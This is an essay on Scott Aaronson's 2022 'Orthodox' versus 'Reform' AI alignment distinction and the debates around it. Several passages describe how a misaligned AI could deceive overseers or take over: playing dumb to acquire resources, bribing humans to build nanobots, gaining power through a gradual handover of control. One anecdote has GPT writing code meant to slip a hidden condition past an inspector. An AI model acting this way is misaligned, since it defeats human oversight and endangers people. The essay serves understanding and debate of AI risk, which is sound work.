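# Scott Aaronson's distinction between "Orthodox" and "Reform" AI alignment

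## What Aaronson's November 2022 post said

AI alignment is the problem of making very capable AI systems act in line with human values or intentions, and the field that studies it. In *Reform AI Alignment*, a short blog post published on 20 November 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson divided the people who worry about AI into two camps. He called the view of AI risk held by Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) "Orthodox". He used "Reform" for the view he shared at the time, that AI is a serious danger connected to the century's other dangers, and that researchers learn most about it from existing systems.

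The field's standard example is an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible at a paperclip factory. The AI is far cleverer than any human, and it invents a nanotechnology that turns the whole solar system into paperclips. Even if the factory's owner forbids that, the AI can still do many other things that the owner didn't think to forbid. Such an AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and it could kill everyone without malice. Aaronson (2022), in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, told this story to a student audience the same month and introduced Yudkowsky to them as the field's prophet.

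Yudkowsky had by then been warning for more than twenty years that AI could kill everyone. He co-founded MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute. From about 2006 he wrote the "Sequences", a long series of essays on reasoning and AI that became basic reading for the online "rationalist" community.

Aaronson, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, came to AI safety after spending most of his career on quantum complexity theory, the study of what quantum computers could do faster than ordinary ones. In June 2022, he announced in *OpenAI!* (Aaronson, 2022) that he was taking a year's leave to work on the theoretical foundations of AI safety at OpenAI, the company behind the text model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2. By his account, one of his students, Paul Christiano, had already left quantum computing for AI safety and helped start OpenAI's safety group. Aaronson wrote the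 November post nearly halfway through his year there, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The labels joke about the differences between branches of Judaism. Orthodox Jews hold that God gave the Torah and its law, and that the law binds them in full. Reform Judaism, which began in nineteenth-century Germany, treats the law as something the Jewish people made and revised over time. Its members keep what they find meaningful, put ethics before ritual, and accept modern scholarship and modern life. Conservative Judaism, which arose largely as a reaction to Reform, keeps the law binding but lets rabbis adapt it. Aaronson, who grew up in a Jewish family and calls his blog *Shtetl-Optimized*, after the Yiddish word for a small Jewish town, could expect many readers to recognize these differences from the labels alone.

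### Where he stood before 2022

Aaronson began blogging in 2005, and many of his readers also read Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. He told Daniel Filan (2023), his interviewer on the podcast AXRP, that he had neither wholeheartedly endorsed their worldview nor dismissed it. He saw no reason why the human brain should be the limit of possible intelligence, since things as mundane as the width of the birth canal had constrained it. His doubts were about how soon anything would happen and what anyone could usefully do in the meantime.

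In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) answered the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected that by about 2045 people would upload their brains to computers and escape death. Aaronson wrote that, if forced at gunpoint to guess, he would say human-level AI was many centuries or millennia away, with the potential for surprises. He gave five reasons, the first of which was that a theorist facing a hopeless problem learns to look for an easier one that somebody will have to solve anyway. In the meantime, war, poverty, disease and climate change still needed attention. He already described belief in the Singularity in religious terms ("the Singulatarian religion"), though he thought it deserved a reply.

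Yudkowsky commented on the post that Aaronson was confusing his ignorance of how to build an AI with positive knowledge that it was far off. He argued that powered flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible both when they were a hundred years away and when they were five years away. It's a good argument, and Aaronson's guess has aged badly by comparison. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 post about the book of that name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Aaronson recalled that he and most of his colleagues had found the worries "comically premature". He had already told the students at the 2022 lecture that Kurzweil had been far more right than most people expected. He remembered once thinking that Kurzweil's claim, that sheer computing power would produce intelligence, was the stupidest thesis he had ever heard.

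His doubt about what to do lasted longer. In the lecture, he asked his audience to suppose that a superintelligent AI might one day decide to kill us all, and that we would be as helpless against it as chimpanzees are against us. He then asked, "What do you want me to do about it?" He saw no experiments or mathematical theory that researchers could use to find out when they had gone wrong, an objection he developed at length in 2023. His reserve was also partly political. He disliked what he described to Filan as a constant emphasis on secrecy, with an elite of rational people who would have to get AI right and should not publish their progress.

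### Two answers to the charge of religion

Aaronson began the 2022 post by saying that many people think AI alignment is little more than a modern end-times religion. In their view, it has prophets, a prophecy, sacred scriptures and even a god, though the god does not exist yet. Aaronson granted that there was some truth in this and gave two replies.

One of Aaronson's replies was that technology advances whether or not you believe in it. He compared the Internet to the old idea of a collective unconscious, except that you are using it, and airplanes to the dream of Icarus, except that they fly. GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 already existed, and he thought a sensible person had to try to imagine their much larger successors a decade later. He regarded it as already settled that such systems would change civilization at least as much as the Internet had. This reply answers only part of the charge. The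 steady improvement of AI makes the subject real but does not support the prophecy. Aaronson acknowledged this, adding at once that none of it meant AI would turn the earth into paperclips or give anyone eternal life in a simulated utopia.

In his other reply, Aaronson accepted the insult and said that if alignment was a religion, it was now big enough to have a thriving Reform branch alongside the Orthodox one. He left Conservative, Reconstructionist and Marxist branches "as a problem for the future". The Conservative branch would react against Reform by moving back towards Orthodoxy. (Reconstructionism is a small American movement that treats Judaism as an evolving civilization.) As far as he could tell, a large fraction of the safety researchers in universities and companies already belonged to Reform, though he gave no count. Two days later he added a note that the computer scientists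 Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman had, by coincidence, just published a long essay with a strikingly similar outlook.

Aaronson developed the analogy further in the comments. He argued that successful fields need both a prophet and someone who produces results that outsiders can check. Quantum computing, he said, had needed David Deutsch, who foresaw it, and Peter Shor, whose algorithm convinced the world. He was therefore happy to give Yudkowsky "the same respect" that "a Reform Jew pays to Moses", which is real respect but well short of obedience.

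### The eight differences, and a ninth

The body of the post lists what Aaronson called differences in doctrine between Orthodox and Reform alignment. He described the list as incomplete but, he hoped, representative. He stated both sides' positions in his own words, and some of the people he disagreed with soon objected to his wording.

1. AI and everything else. For the Orthodox, a few elite engineers will settle over the next decade or two whether humanity survives, and climate change, drought, American democracy or a war over Taiwan matter only insofar as they affect those engineers. Reform people think AI may well threaten civilization this century, but that the other dangers may too and that they all interact. An invasion of Taiwan, for example, might change which great power gets the processors that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC produces.

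2. Public outreach. The Orthodox expect little from it, since most people can't understand the issue and somebody will have to save them from AI despite themselves. Aaronson thought that winning broad public support for one's preferred AI policy was close to a "deontological imperative", a duty that binds you even when ignoring it looks useful.

3. Misaligned AI or misuse. What the Orthodox fear, almost exclusively, is an agentic AI (one that plans and acts over many steps towards a goal) that deceives humans while it works to destroy them, all in order to maximize some strange utility function, the internal score it tries to push as high as it can. Reform people entertain the possibility. They worry at least as much about bad humans who turn a powerful AI into a weapon, and they expect that to endanger human survival much earlier.

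4. Research on existing systems. Models like GPT-3 hold limited interest for the Orthodox, who regard the dangers of such systems as basically trivial beside the one to come. To the Reform camp, work on them is one of the only ways to get feedback from the world about which safety ideas are promising.

5. Fast or slow takeoff. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and "FOOM" is a very fast one. The word is a sound effect that, according to The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, comes straight out of children's cartoons; Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over the idea at book length from late 2008. In Aaronson's version of the Orthodox fear, an AI goes from looking innocuous to plotting to kill all humans within hours or days. The Reform fear is a "slow-moving trainwreck". As with climate change, well-informed people see the disaster coming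 decades ahead and can't line up everyone's incentives to prevent it.

6. The pivotal act. This is a single drastic action, perhaps with the help of an aligned AI, that stops anyone from ever building a misaligned one. Aaronson's example was a worldwide surveillance regime that an aligned AI would impose. He wrote that the Orthodox talk about such acts a lot, while Reform people worry more that the act would cause the very calamity it was meant to avert.

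7. Mainstream science. The Orthodox feel a need to repudiate its norms, which they consider too slow for the emergency. Reform people want to bring mainstream science on board. Aaronson later compared the scientific literature to a blockchain, the shared ledger behind bitcoin: anyone may add a block, but nobody can split off a private chain and keep the authority of the main one.

8. The limits of pure intelligence. A superintelligence, on the Orthodox account, could take over the world from a standing start, for instance by messaging a laboratory and tricking it into making nanobots. Aaronson replied that "here just like in high school" intelligence alone gets you only so far. Even a misaligned agentic AI would need a stable power source, robust interfaces to the physical world and probably human allies before it posed much of an existential threat.

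A few of these differences are forecasts that events could settle, such as how fast takeoff goes or whether misuse becomes deadly before misalignment does. Others concern conduct, such as whether to court the public or publish in journals. Several are differences of degree. The Reform believer in the list rarely says that an Orthodox fear is impossible, only that something else worries him more, so the camps are less sharply divided than their names suggest.

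Aaronson closed the post by asking what he had missed, and in comment 85 he added a ninth difference. He wrote that Reform people feel a constant urge to explain the basic tenets to those who find them ridiculous, hoping to find common ground. The Orthodox are sure enough of the tenets not to care about ridicule, which frees them to "debate the finer points of the law". By then, Aaronson had spent many of his own replies in the thread explaining basic tenets. He remarked that he had to insist to Steven Pinker's admirers that superhuman AI was a coherent idea and might arrive this century, and to Yudkowsky's admirers that it would not more or less automatically go FOOM.

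The list contains little argument, as Aaronson acknowledged in comment 30. He wrote that he had never explicitly argued that Reform was right and Orthodoxy wrong, and had only suggested his leanings, "writing checks that will need to be cashed later".

### Near-term harms

In his eight differences between the camps, Aaronson set AI beside climate change, war and threats to democracy, and the misuse he had in mind under the third difference could end civilization. The differences therefore don't support reading Reform as the camp concerned with today's chatbots and Orthodoxy as the camp concerned with extinction.

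Aaronson addressed everyday harms in comment 12, replying to a reader who thought the study of AI risk was a pure waste of resources. He said GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 had already needed a safety team. Without one, he argued, they would have produced racist invective, violent and sexually explicit material, deepfakes and bad medical advice, and the backlash would have forced OpenAI to withdraw them. He expected worse as the systems improved at impersonation, propaganda and academic plagiarism.

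In comment 96, he described alignment as the problem of building extremely intelligent systems that act broadly in line with human values, "whatever that means". He wrote that an AI that asked people what they wanted, or merely left them alone, would be more aligned than one that burned them for fuel. He admitted that the border with ordinary AI research is fuzzy, since engineers are always trying to make a system do what they want. InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT to follow instructions, started as alignment work and ended up making the model more capable. His rough test for alignment research was an interest in catastrophic failure, much as aviation safety is its own field within aeronautics. He preferred the term "AI safety" for the research as a whole because it covers everything from present misuses of GPT to the alignment of hypothetical AIs in the far future, though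 he said the choice of name wasn't among his top ten concerns.

In the lecture, Aaronson also said he wanted one science that could cover the whole range of worries about AI. He described two communities that despise each other: "AI ethics", whose adherents worry about racist outputs and corporate greed, and "AI alignment", whose adherents worry about the end of the world. In the November post, Reform was one faction of the people who fear for civilization, but by May 2023 he used the label mainly for an approach that would connect them with the people who fear for the present. *Reform AI Alignment* (Aaronson 2023), the slides for a talk in Montenegro, has the motto "Whatever the worry, start where you can make progress!" and sets Reform beside both communities.

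### His numbers

A reader asked Aaronson for his probability that AI would cause human extinction by the end of the century, and mentioned that the philosopher Toby Ord had put it at around 10%. In comment 16, Aaronson instead gave at least a one in six chance of human extinction from any cause within a century, citing Ord in support. If extinction came, he thought it more likely than not that AI would have played a role, because he expected AI to play a role in everything before long. He still considered scenarios in which bad humans misuse an AI, or ally themselves with one, far more likely than a paperclip-style takeover. He added that we would be lucky to survive until such a takeover became the most likely cause of extinction.

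The one in six is therefore not an estimate of the danger from misaligned AI, and the comment doesn't give one. When several readers pressed him for his estimate, which people in the field call "p(doom)", he declined in comment 138. He joked that such requests were a central reason he had avoided the subject for fifteen years. He likes to say, when asked when useful quantum computers will arrive, that if he had any special insight into such things he would be a rich investor and not a professor. He also appealed to "Knightian uncertainty", the idea that some unknowns don't come with usable odds, and described it as refusing to take either side of a bet. People did sometimes provoke him into stating a probability, but he kept those numbers separate from claims for which he had careful arguments. He had told another reader that the deepest reason he was Reform was that it seemed the most comfortable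 place for someone who admits he doesn't know.

In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson eventually put the chance that a superintelligent AI destroys all humans at 2%. This figure covers a much narrower outcome than the one in six of 2022. He said he took the geometric mean of what his rationalist friends might consider sane (about 50%) and what all his other friends might (about 0.1%), so that both camps would sneer at him equally.

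## How readers answered the post

Aaronson's post drew 190 comments. They included a point-by-point defense of the Orthodox camp, a long argument about whether intelligence brings power, complaints about the labels, and objections from readers who thought both camps' worries were unfounded. Other comments discussed nuclear power and bitcoin.

### The exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who, like Aaronson, worked at OpenAI at the time, defended the Orthodox side. In comment 9 he called the first four differences "a bit lopsided/biased but basically right" and the last four unfair mischaracterizations. Aaronson answered in comment 30 that even the corrections to the last four struck him as quibbles, and Kokotajlo replied in comment 140. He was friendly throughout, but he thought people should hear the Orthodox position from a believer, and he offered to write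 a list as biased against Reform as Aaronson's was against Orthodoxy.

Kokotajlo told Aaronson to "crunch the numbers" on how AI compares with other dangers. He wrote that climate change, nuclear war and engineered pandemics are large risks in absolute terms but small beside misaligned AI. In his view, the outcome ultimately depends on whether a thousand or so engineers do a good job on safety, whether or not you call them elite. Aaronson thought this assumed the conclusion. He expected AI's interfaces with the physical world to limit it severely for at least another century, so even an AI that wanted to kill everyone would have to work mostly through dangers we already know about, such as pandemics and nuclear weapons. Another commenter, Zack Davis, asked how well people in 1922 would have predicted what machines still couldn't do in 2022.

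Kokotajlo and Aaronson came closer to agreeing on public outreach. Kokotajlo compared AI to vaccines, which the public supports without being able to judge the science, and asked whether Aaronson would really put outreach first even if that looked likely to doom the world. Aaronson said that if safety experts could save the world only by doing something they couldn't justify to the public, they should of course do it. But before believing he was in that situation, he would remind himself about 500 times that he was "running on corrupted hardware". The phrase is Yudkowsky's warning about human judgment, which people were quoting that month because of the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Kokotajlo replied that by that standard he and Yudkowsky were both Reform on this point. He also asked whether OpenAI had sought anyone's approval before releasing GPT-3.

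Kokotajlo guessed that humans would be able to destroy the world with AI about one year before an AI could do it alone, and that there was roughly a 5% chance that they would do so in that year. He found this terrifying, but thought the risk from misaligned AI was a lot higher. Aaronson guessed that the gap was decades. If he was right, misuse by humans is the first problem to work on, but if the gap is one year, any plan has to cover both dangers at once.

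Discussing research with existing systems, Kokotajlo agreed that feedback from reality is hard to get. He said this is why the Orthodox are so pessimistic, since people have a terrible record of solving problems without it. He asked how DALL-E's failures could teach anyone to align an AI that might be deceiving them. Aaronson listed several lessons from recent years, including that a little extra training can suppress a surprising amount of a language model's misbehavior, and that researchers can look inside a model trained to lie and find a trace of the true answer. Kokotajlo was excited only by the work on looking inside models. He expected the methods that make current models behave to fail on much smarter ones.

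Kokotajlo's complaint about the last four differences is stronger on some points than others. He objected that "hours or days" was too short for takeoff and that Yudkowsky had often mentioned periods like six months. Kokotajlo himself had been predicting a few months to a few years, though he had lately come to expect a faster takeoff. Aaronson remembered hours or days from Yudkowsky's writing in the Sequences period and asked if anyone had a link. Yudkowsky had indeed said in his 2008 debate with Hanson that by "fast" he meant weeks or hours, not years or decades. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives his range as a few hours to a few years, depending on when you start counting, and *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 look back at these scenarios, gives "days, weeks, maybe months". So Aaronson had described the short end of Yudkowsky's range.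 Aaronson then proposed calling a takeoff of a year or less "FOOM", one of a decade or more "not-FOOM", and anything in between indeterminate. He firmly expected not-FOOM. Kokotajlo was delighted to have found a real point of disagreement, and said he was pretty confident of less than a decade and could easily imagine less than a year.

Kokotajlo had a better case on the pivotal act. The Orthodox also worry that such an act could cause a calamity, he wrote, but they think that if nobody performs one, somebody will build a misaligned AI. The standard example was also much milder than worldwide surveillance. It was to use a narrow AI to work out how to upload alignment researchers to computers, where they could think faster. Kokotajlo nonetheless wanted to drop the term, because it gave people an excuse to build more powerful AI on the grounds that they would use it for good. Aaronson thought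 the term didn't help, because we know too little about what a useful pivotal act would be.

Kokotajlo said the Orthodox would love to have mainstream science on board but find it too slow. He rejected the phrase "repudiating its norms" if it meant lowering standards of evidence, but accepted it as a disagreement about strategy if it meant sending research straight to the AI companies without waiting for journal publication. He had been a graduate student, and the replication crisis had left him jaded about universities.

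On the power of pure intelligence, Kokotajlo protested that "of course" an AI needs electricity and some hold on the physical world. The Orthodox claim is only that a smart enough AI would get these fairly easily, for instance by playing dumb and then persuading or hacking its way to them. Aaronson's lab that makes nanobots on request did have a precedent in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, published five months before Aaronson's post. *AGI Ruin* says that a sufficiently powerful mind with any decent channel to the world "will not find it difficult" to gain overpowering capabilities without human infrastructure. Its example is an AI that emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins, then bribes or persuades an unwitting human to mix them. Aaronson expected enormous bottlenecks at this step. Kokotajlo thought the real question was how hard it would be for an AI to find human allies, and he expected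 people to hand over control readily.

### Timelines

In comment 140, Kokotajlo repeatedly attributed their differences to Aaronson's seemingly much longer timelines (estimates of how long AI will take to reach a given level). If superhuman AI were a hundred years away, Kokotajlo wrote, the Reform position would be correct "pretty much across the board". He said he would be Reform himself if he expected it to take several decades, or if he were confident that takeoff would last more than ten years. He asked for Aaronson's estimate and guessed that it was a century or more.

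Aaronson didn't give one in the thread, and Kokotajlo's guess doesn't quite fit what Aaronson had written. His "at least the next century" was about AI's access to the physical world, and he had told Pinker's admirers that superhuman AI might arrive this century. Someone can expect brilliant AI fairly soon and still think a lack of good robots will hold it back for a long time, so the guess leaves out part of the dispute.

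Differing expectations about when superhuman AI will arrive do explain a lot of the disagreement, though. Winning over the public and the universities takes decades, and so does working out safety methods by trial and error on successive generations of systems. Someone who expects superhuman AI within ten years will see most of the Reform program as too slow, while someone who expects it in 2100 will see the Orthodox as reckless for skipping it. AI has since advanced at a pace much closer to what Kokotajlo expected.

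Aaronson gave a different reason for his view in comment 33. A reader had asked whether his feel for computational complexity made the slow trainwreck seem more likely to him. He replied that it didn't really. He said it would be extraordinary to forecast the whole future of civilization from one technological advance while knowing almost nothing else about the world at the time, and he didn't think it had ever happened.

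### Does intelligence bring power?

Aaronson said he got a lot of flak for writing that intelligence has limits "here just like in high school". John Lawrence Aspden replied that pure intelligence had worked very well for him in high school, and asked where charisma comes from if not the brain. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, made the same point in comment 35, arguing that charisma is a product of the mind and that an AI need not copy a nerd's personality. She added that one system could combine the talents of a scientist, a politician, a businessman and a general.

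Aaronson asked in comment 47 why, in that case, Fields Medalists (winners of the best-known prize in mathematics) don't rule the world. If the people who do rule it are smarter, he wrote, we might as well stop talking about intelligence and talk directly about the "ability to attain wealth and power". Several readers answered that mathematicians mostly don't want to rule. Kosoy answered that "intelligence" in this debate had always meant the ability to attain your goals, whatever they are, under substantial uncertainty about the world.

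Aaronson's fullest reply came in comment 137, where he denied confusing two meanings of the word. He saw it as a central Orthodox intuition that a superhuman AI would never agree to take orders from creatures far less intelligent than itself. He countered that most big companies have employees who are smarter than the chief executive, and most governments have mid-level staffers who are smarter than the president. He attributed leaders' rise instead to their ability to signal credibly to a large enough faction that they share its values, which sometimes takes intelligence and is sometimes helped by a lack of it.

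Kosoy rejected this account of the Orthodox in comment 142. She argued that the AI in the paperclip story searches for plans that lead to many paperclips, and the plans it finds happen to use up the humans. It doesn't resent its orders, since wounded pride is a matter of "primate status politics". She added that the ability to signal credibly must itself come from some process of thought, so an AI could have more of that ability too.

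Kosoy has the stronger argument. The smart staffer who obeys a duller president shares most of the president's interests, lives under the same laws, and isn't that much smarter. None of this has to be true of a misaligned AI, and an AI's obedience while it is weak is no evidence of what it will do later. But Aaronson's retort about wealth and power does expose a weakness in her definition. If an AI counts as superintelligent only when it is superhuman at achieving its goals, then it is almost true by definition that a superintelligence could take over. The open question is then whether anyone will build one, since an AI that beats every mathematician at proofs might still be poor at politics.

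Kosoy's strongest argument, in comment 35, doesn't depend on the definition. She called it a relatively minor point whether an AI could seize power from scratch. If takeoff is slow, as Aaronson expected, she argued that people will gradually put AI in charge of everything because it does the work better and more cheaply. They will patch over the accidents along the way, and humanity will eventually face an AI civilization that already runs the machinery it needs to survive. Much later in the thread, Gustavo Lacerda asked Aaronson how he could be sure that people weren't already giving AI the power source, interfaces and human allies it would need, but nobody answered him.

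### Complaints about the labels

Connor Flexman, who leaned more Reform than his friends on many of the points, wrote in comment 166 that the post turned two loose tendencies into opposing teams. He called many of the Orthodox positions in it "moral strawmen". He argued that a view is hard to defend once someone has described it as elitist and overconfident, even if it is true. If public opinion really can't do much to help align an AI, people who say so after a post like this will have to defend their character as well. Aaronson did not reply. This seems to me the best complaint about tone, because it shows how the wording could make people worse at finding out who is right.

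A harsher reader on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, said that Aaronson had reinforced the idea that AI safety is a religion, invented two factions, given his opponents a name that suggests conformity and his own side one that suggests improvement, and immediately begun writing "we". Another reader there doubted that Aaronson had divided the field in the right place, and said that if the post described anything real, it was the older disagreement between Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano's side thinks that researchers can develop alignment methods on systems like today's and carry them forward as the systems grow. Yudkowsky's side expects a sudden jump in ability, after which those methods stop working. That disagreement accounts well for the differences over existing systems and the speed of takeoff, but has much less to do with public outreach or with whether to fear bad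 humans more than bad AI. Aaronson put Christiano somewhere between the two camps on how research should relate to mainstream science.

Other readers compared their own views with the list. Ilio, in comment 11, sided with Reform on five of the eight differences, with Orthodox on two and with neither on one. A participant on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with six statements on one side and two on the other. A reader in comment 4 said that Aaronson's divisions split the real clusters of opinion, since plenty of people don't think we are doomed but are still wary of public advocacy. Kosoy pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised research on existing models at the AI company Anthropic and the research group Redwood, and that MIRI had its own language-model project.

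Participants in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion also saw some benefits in the distinction. The Reform label might let people take the arguments seriously without joining a group that sounded radical. It could also teach outsiders that there was more than one camp, which would be progress, just as knowing about four personality types is better than assuming everyone is like you. The worry was that people would drift towards whichever of Aaronson's two descriptions was closer to their views and stop looking for positions that fit neither.

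In a later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk, and found two clusters of beliefs. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that we can always turn it off and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation. Reform doesn't fit neatly into either group, since someone who mainly fears bad humans armed with AI can regard it as a tool and still be very worried. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and about 9% of those who did were safety researchers, far too few to show whether people who worry about AI divide into Orthodox and Reform.

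### The skeptics

Hyman Rosen liked the analogy with Judaism because he thought both branches were wrong there too. He didn't expect the AI risk that people make careers of to exist for decades, possibly centuries, and he thought that if it ever came, it would look like nothing they had anticipated. He wrote in comment 26 that language models matched patterns in their training data and were no more likely to take over than his spell checker was to want to become emperor. Aaronson granted that the models of 2022 had no long-term memory and couldn't run code or use the Internet on their own to carry out a request, but he asked how long Rosen thought it would be before companies built models that could. Companies built such models soon afterward.

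The physicist Mark Srednicki argued that natural intelligence took millions of years to evolve and develops in a body that constantly takes in information and acts on its surroundings, and that nobody was proposing anything close to this for AI. Aaronson replied that the Wright brothers needed only three years to do what took birds millions of years. Srednicki objected that no airplane forages for its own fuel. Aaronson answered that human technology can't forage either, yet has driven thousands of species to extinction or close to it. Srednicki said that what he saw reminded him of the Sidney Harris cartoon in which the second step of a proof reads "then a miracle occurs", and that he wanted a scientifically plausible route to general AI.

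Srednicki proposed teaching an AI basic number theory and testing whether it could find the elementary proof of the prime number theorem, which Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg discovered in the 1940s. Aaronson thought that would take a while and made him promise not to raise the standard later. Srednicki promised to be impressed, but said that even this wouldn't persuade him that an AI with long-term goals was any nearer. AI systems have since proved much harder theorems. This refutes his pessimism about AI's mathematical ability but not his doubt about long-term goals, since he had separated the two in advance.

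Another skeptic, ultimaniacy, argued in comment 22 that Reform had kept the theory's name but dropped its content, and proposed calling it "Cultural AI Alignment", after people who admire the Gospels without believing them. Ultimaniacy thought everyone agrees that products should do what their makers want, and that only two claims set Yudkowsky apart: that AI will probably go FOOM, and that the default result is the rapid death of everyone. On this view, there is no room for trial and error if both claims are true, but without them AI is one more risky technology. In comment 184, R, a longtime skeptic, wrote that he and Aaronson hardly disagreed except about labels. He suggested asking each camp whether it makes sense to bomb the chip factories, or to plant a tree that won't bear fruit for years.

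I think ultimaniacy is right that the case for dropping everything else depends heavily on FOOM. But in Kosoy's story, a gradual handover leads to the same bad end without FOOM, so rejecting FOOM doesn't make AI an ordinary risk. The case for Reform needed an answer to that story, and the eight differences don't include one.

### The charge of following status

In comment 163, Simon accused Aaronson of following fashion. He wrote that Aaronson refused to accept the danger from AI when it was a fringe idea, then "changed his mind" and went to OpenAI once it became fairly respectable. According to Simon, Aaronson merely "entertained" the full MIRI scenario because it still wasn't respectable enough, and then cast himself as a brave reformer.

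Aaronson replied in comment 168 that this version of events was "not entirely false". He called the scientific consensus an "absolutely terrifying Leviathan" that had succeeded where millennia of other attempts to understand the world had failed, and he compared it to a blockchain. Some new blocks change the direction of the whole chain or undo decades of earlier ones, but each has to connect to the chain through mathematics or observation. Sometimes, he wrote, an iconoclast plants a stake far away and says the chain ought to be there. If the chain moves part of the way towards it twenty years later, the iconoclast laughs at the careerists who waited until it was safe. The careerists feel as if they had landed a spacecraft on Mars and were being asked to give a science-fiction writer the main credit.

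Simon questions Aaronson's motives, but Aaronson could be timid and still be right. Aaronson's reply is sensible as a general policy, because most positions far from the chain are wrong. He also admits that people who follow the chain will be late whenever an iconoclast turns out to be right. In most of science, being late means some embarrassment and a few years' delay. The Orthodox complaint was that with AI we might not have those years, and the blockchain comparison doesn't address this.

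A reader named Ilio challenged Aaronson from the other side, recalling that he had defended the possibility of superintelligence against Steven Pinker. Ilio thought Aaronson had sounded Orthodox then, and Pinker Reform. Aaronson replied, with a smile, that this was "the curse of the moderate."

### Who else used the labels

The labels reached a wider public within a month. In her Quanta Magazine column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (13 December 2022), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote that to many outsiders alignment looks like a religion, with revered leaders and unquestioned doctrine. She cited Aaronson on the "Orthodox" and "Reform" branches of the "AI alignment faith" and quoted him on how they differ about misuse, but left out his point about technological progress. Mind Matters (2022), a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, reprinted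 the passage. Mitchell's use of the labels gives some support to the LessWrong reader who had feared that the joke would strengthen the religious comparison.

Mitchell herself doubted the orthogonality thesis, an assumption more basic than anything the two camps disagreed about. The thesis, which the alignment community relies on, says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Mitchell saw nothing in psychology or neuroscience to support it. In humans, intelligence is closely tied to goals, values and a social setting, so she thought it more likely that an intelligent machine would develop goals through its own upbringing than that engineers could simply insert them. Her view counts against the idea of a brilliant machine that pursues whatever goal someone types in, such as making paperclips. But a machine that develops goals through its upbringing may well end up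 with ones its makers never intended.

In April 2023, Filan opened his long podcast interview by asking Aaronson to explain "Reform" alignment. The labels don't seem to have spread much beyond discussions involving Aaronson. When Field complained in 2025 that the online debate had turned tribal, Field gave "doomer" and "accelerationist" as the examples of name-calling.

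## Aaronson's 2023 case for research on present systems

In his November post, Aaronson gave almost no argument for the fourth difference, the Reform view that researchers should learn about safety from the systems they already have. He argued for it over the following months, most fully in his interview with Filan.

### Theory or data

Aaronson started from a general rule about science, telling Filan that a field needs either a clear mathematical theory or experiments and data to make progress, however important its problem is. Either one provides an external check that can show researchers they were wrong and need to try another approach. He had already stated this rule in his 2022 lecture, where he warned that a field without such feedback may become like a cult, in which the important problems are whichever ones the leaders call important.

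Quantum computing has in a sense had a theory since 1926, when Schrödinger wrote down his equation, so theorists could prove things about computers that nobody had built, long before there were useful machines. Deep learning, the method behind GPT, has hardly any theory to explain its success, but engineers can try things on an enormous scale and keep what works. String theory has neither experiments that bear directly on its questions nor a complete mathematical definition. Filan objected that parts of it are rigorous enough to fill a textbook. Aaronson agreed, and said string theorists had made their progress by breaking off pieces they could define and study separately.

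Aaronson thought alignment had spent decades with neither theory nor data. At MIRI, he had seen people reason from first principles about an arbitrarily powerful mind, which he called almost a form of theology, though not as an insult. Language models changed this, because people were going to misuse them and researchers could test whether a safeguard worked.

Aaronson found it ironic that he and Yudkowsky had "literally switched positions". Yudkowsky had spent decades urging everyone who could to work on AI safety, while Aaronson kept his distance. Now Yudkowsky thought humanity was doomed, just as Aaronson was becoming interested in the subject. Filan pointed out that Yudkowsky still wanted people to try. Aaronson agreed, but thought that many people without Yudkowsky's detachment would see how depressed he was and give up. So the two had switched views on whether the research was likely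 to succeed.

Filan also asked what catching students who cheat with GPT has to do with the fate of civilization. Aaronson compared it to work on P versus NP, the great open question of his field, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Nobody knows how far off the answer is, but researchers have solved many smaller problems that probably had to be solved first. He argued that if a continuous line runs from GPT to a truly dangerous AI, there should also be a path from GPT's safeguards to safeguards for that AI, and that if there is no such line, there may be less to worry about. That last step is too quick, because the line might be missing if the danger arrives abruptly, and then today's safeguards would be useless and the danger just as great.

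### Will deception grow gradually?

The argument therefore depends on how AIs learn to deceive, since researchers can't get data about the intentions of an AI that hides them perfectly. Aaronson expected deception to improve gradually, like other abilities. Before any AI plots to take over the world, there should be AIs that try to deceive people and do it badly, or that fool one person and not another. He told Filan that when GPT was asked for a sorting program that would treat the number five differently without an inspector noticing, it wrote code with a condition called "not five" that was true when the number *was* five. He rated this at about a preschooler's level, and thought researchers could next work out how to deal with an AI as deceitful as an elementary school student.

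His evidence was mostly GPT's progress in mathematics. Early versions struggled with the simplest problems. Later ones managed high-school word problems but still failed at college level, making the same mistakes, in the same confident tone, that he had seen in a thousand exams. Boaz Barak made a related point in a comment on Aaronson's March 2023 post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?* AIs still mislabeled some pictures more than a decade after the breakthrough in image recognition, so Barak saw no reason to expect them to deceive flawlessly. But an AI only has to deceive well enough to get past the people checking it.

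Critics object that if a superhuman agent is misaligned and strong enough to defeat humans, researchers won't get another experiment after the first failure. A weak deceiver may also be a poor model of a strong one, because the weak one can't reliably tell a test from real use. A questioner at the 2022 lecture asked whether these controls would select for AIs that are good at getting past them, and Aaronson said yes. Such critics can accept his rule about theory and data but draw the opposite conclusion from it. If experiments can't reach the dangerous case, the field needs a mathematical theory, which nobody had, before that case arises.

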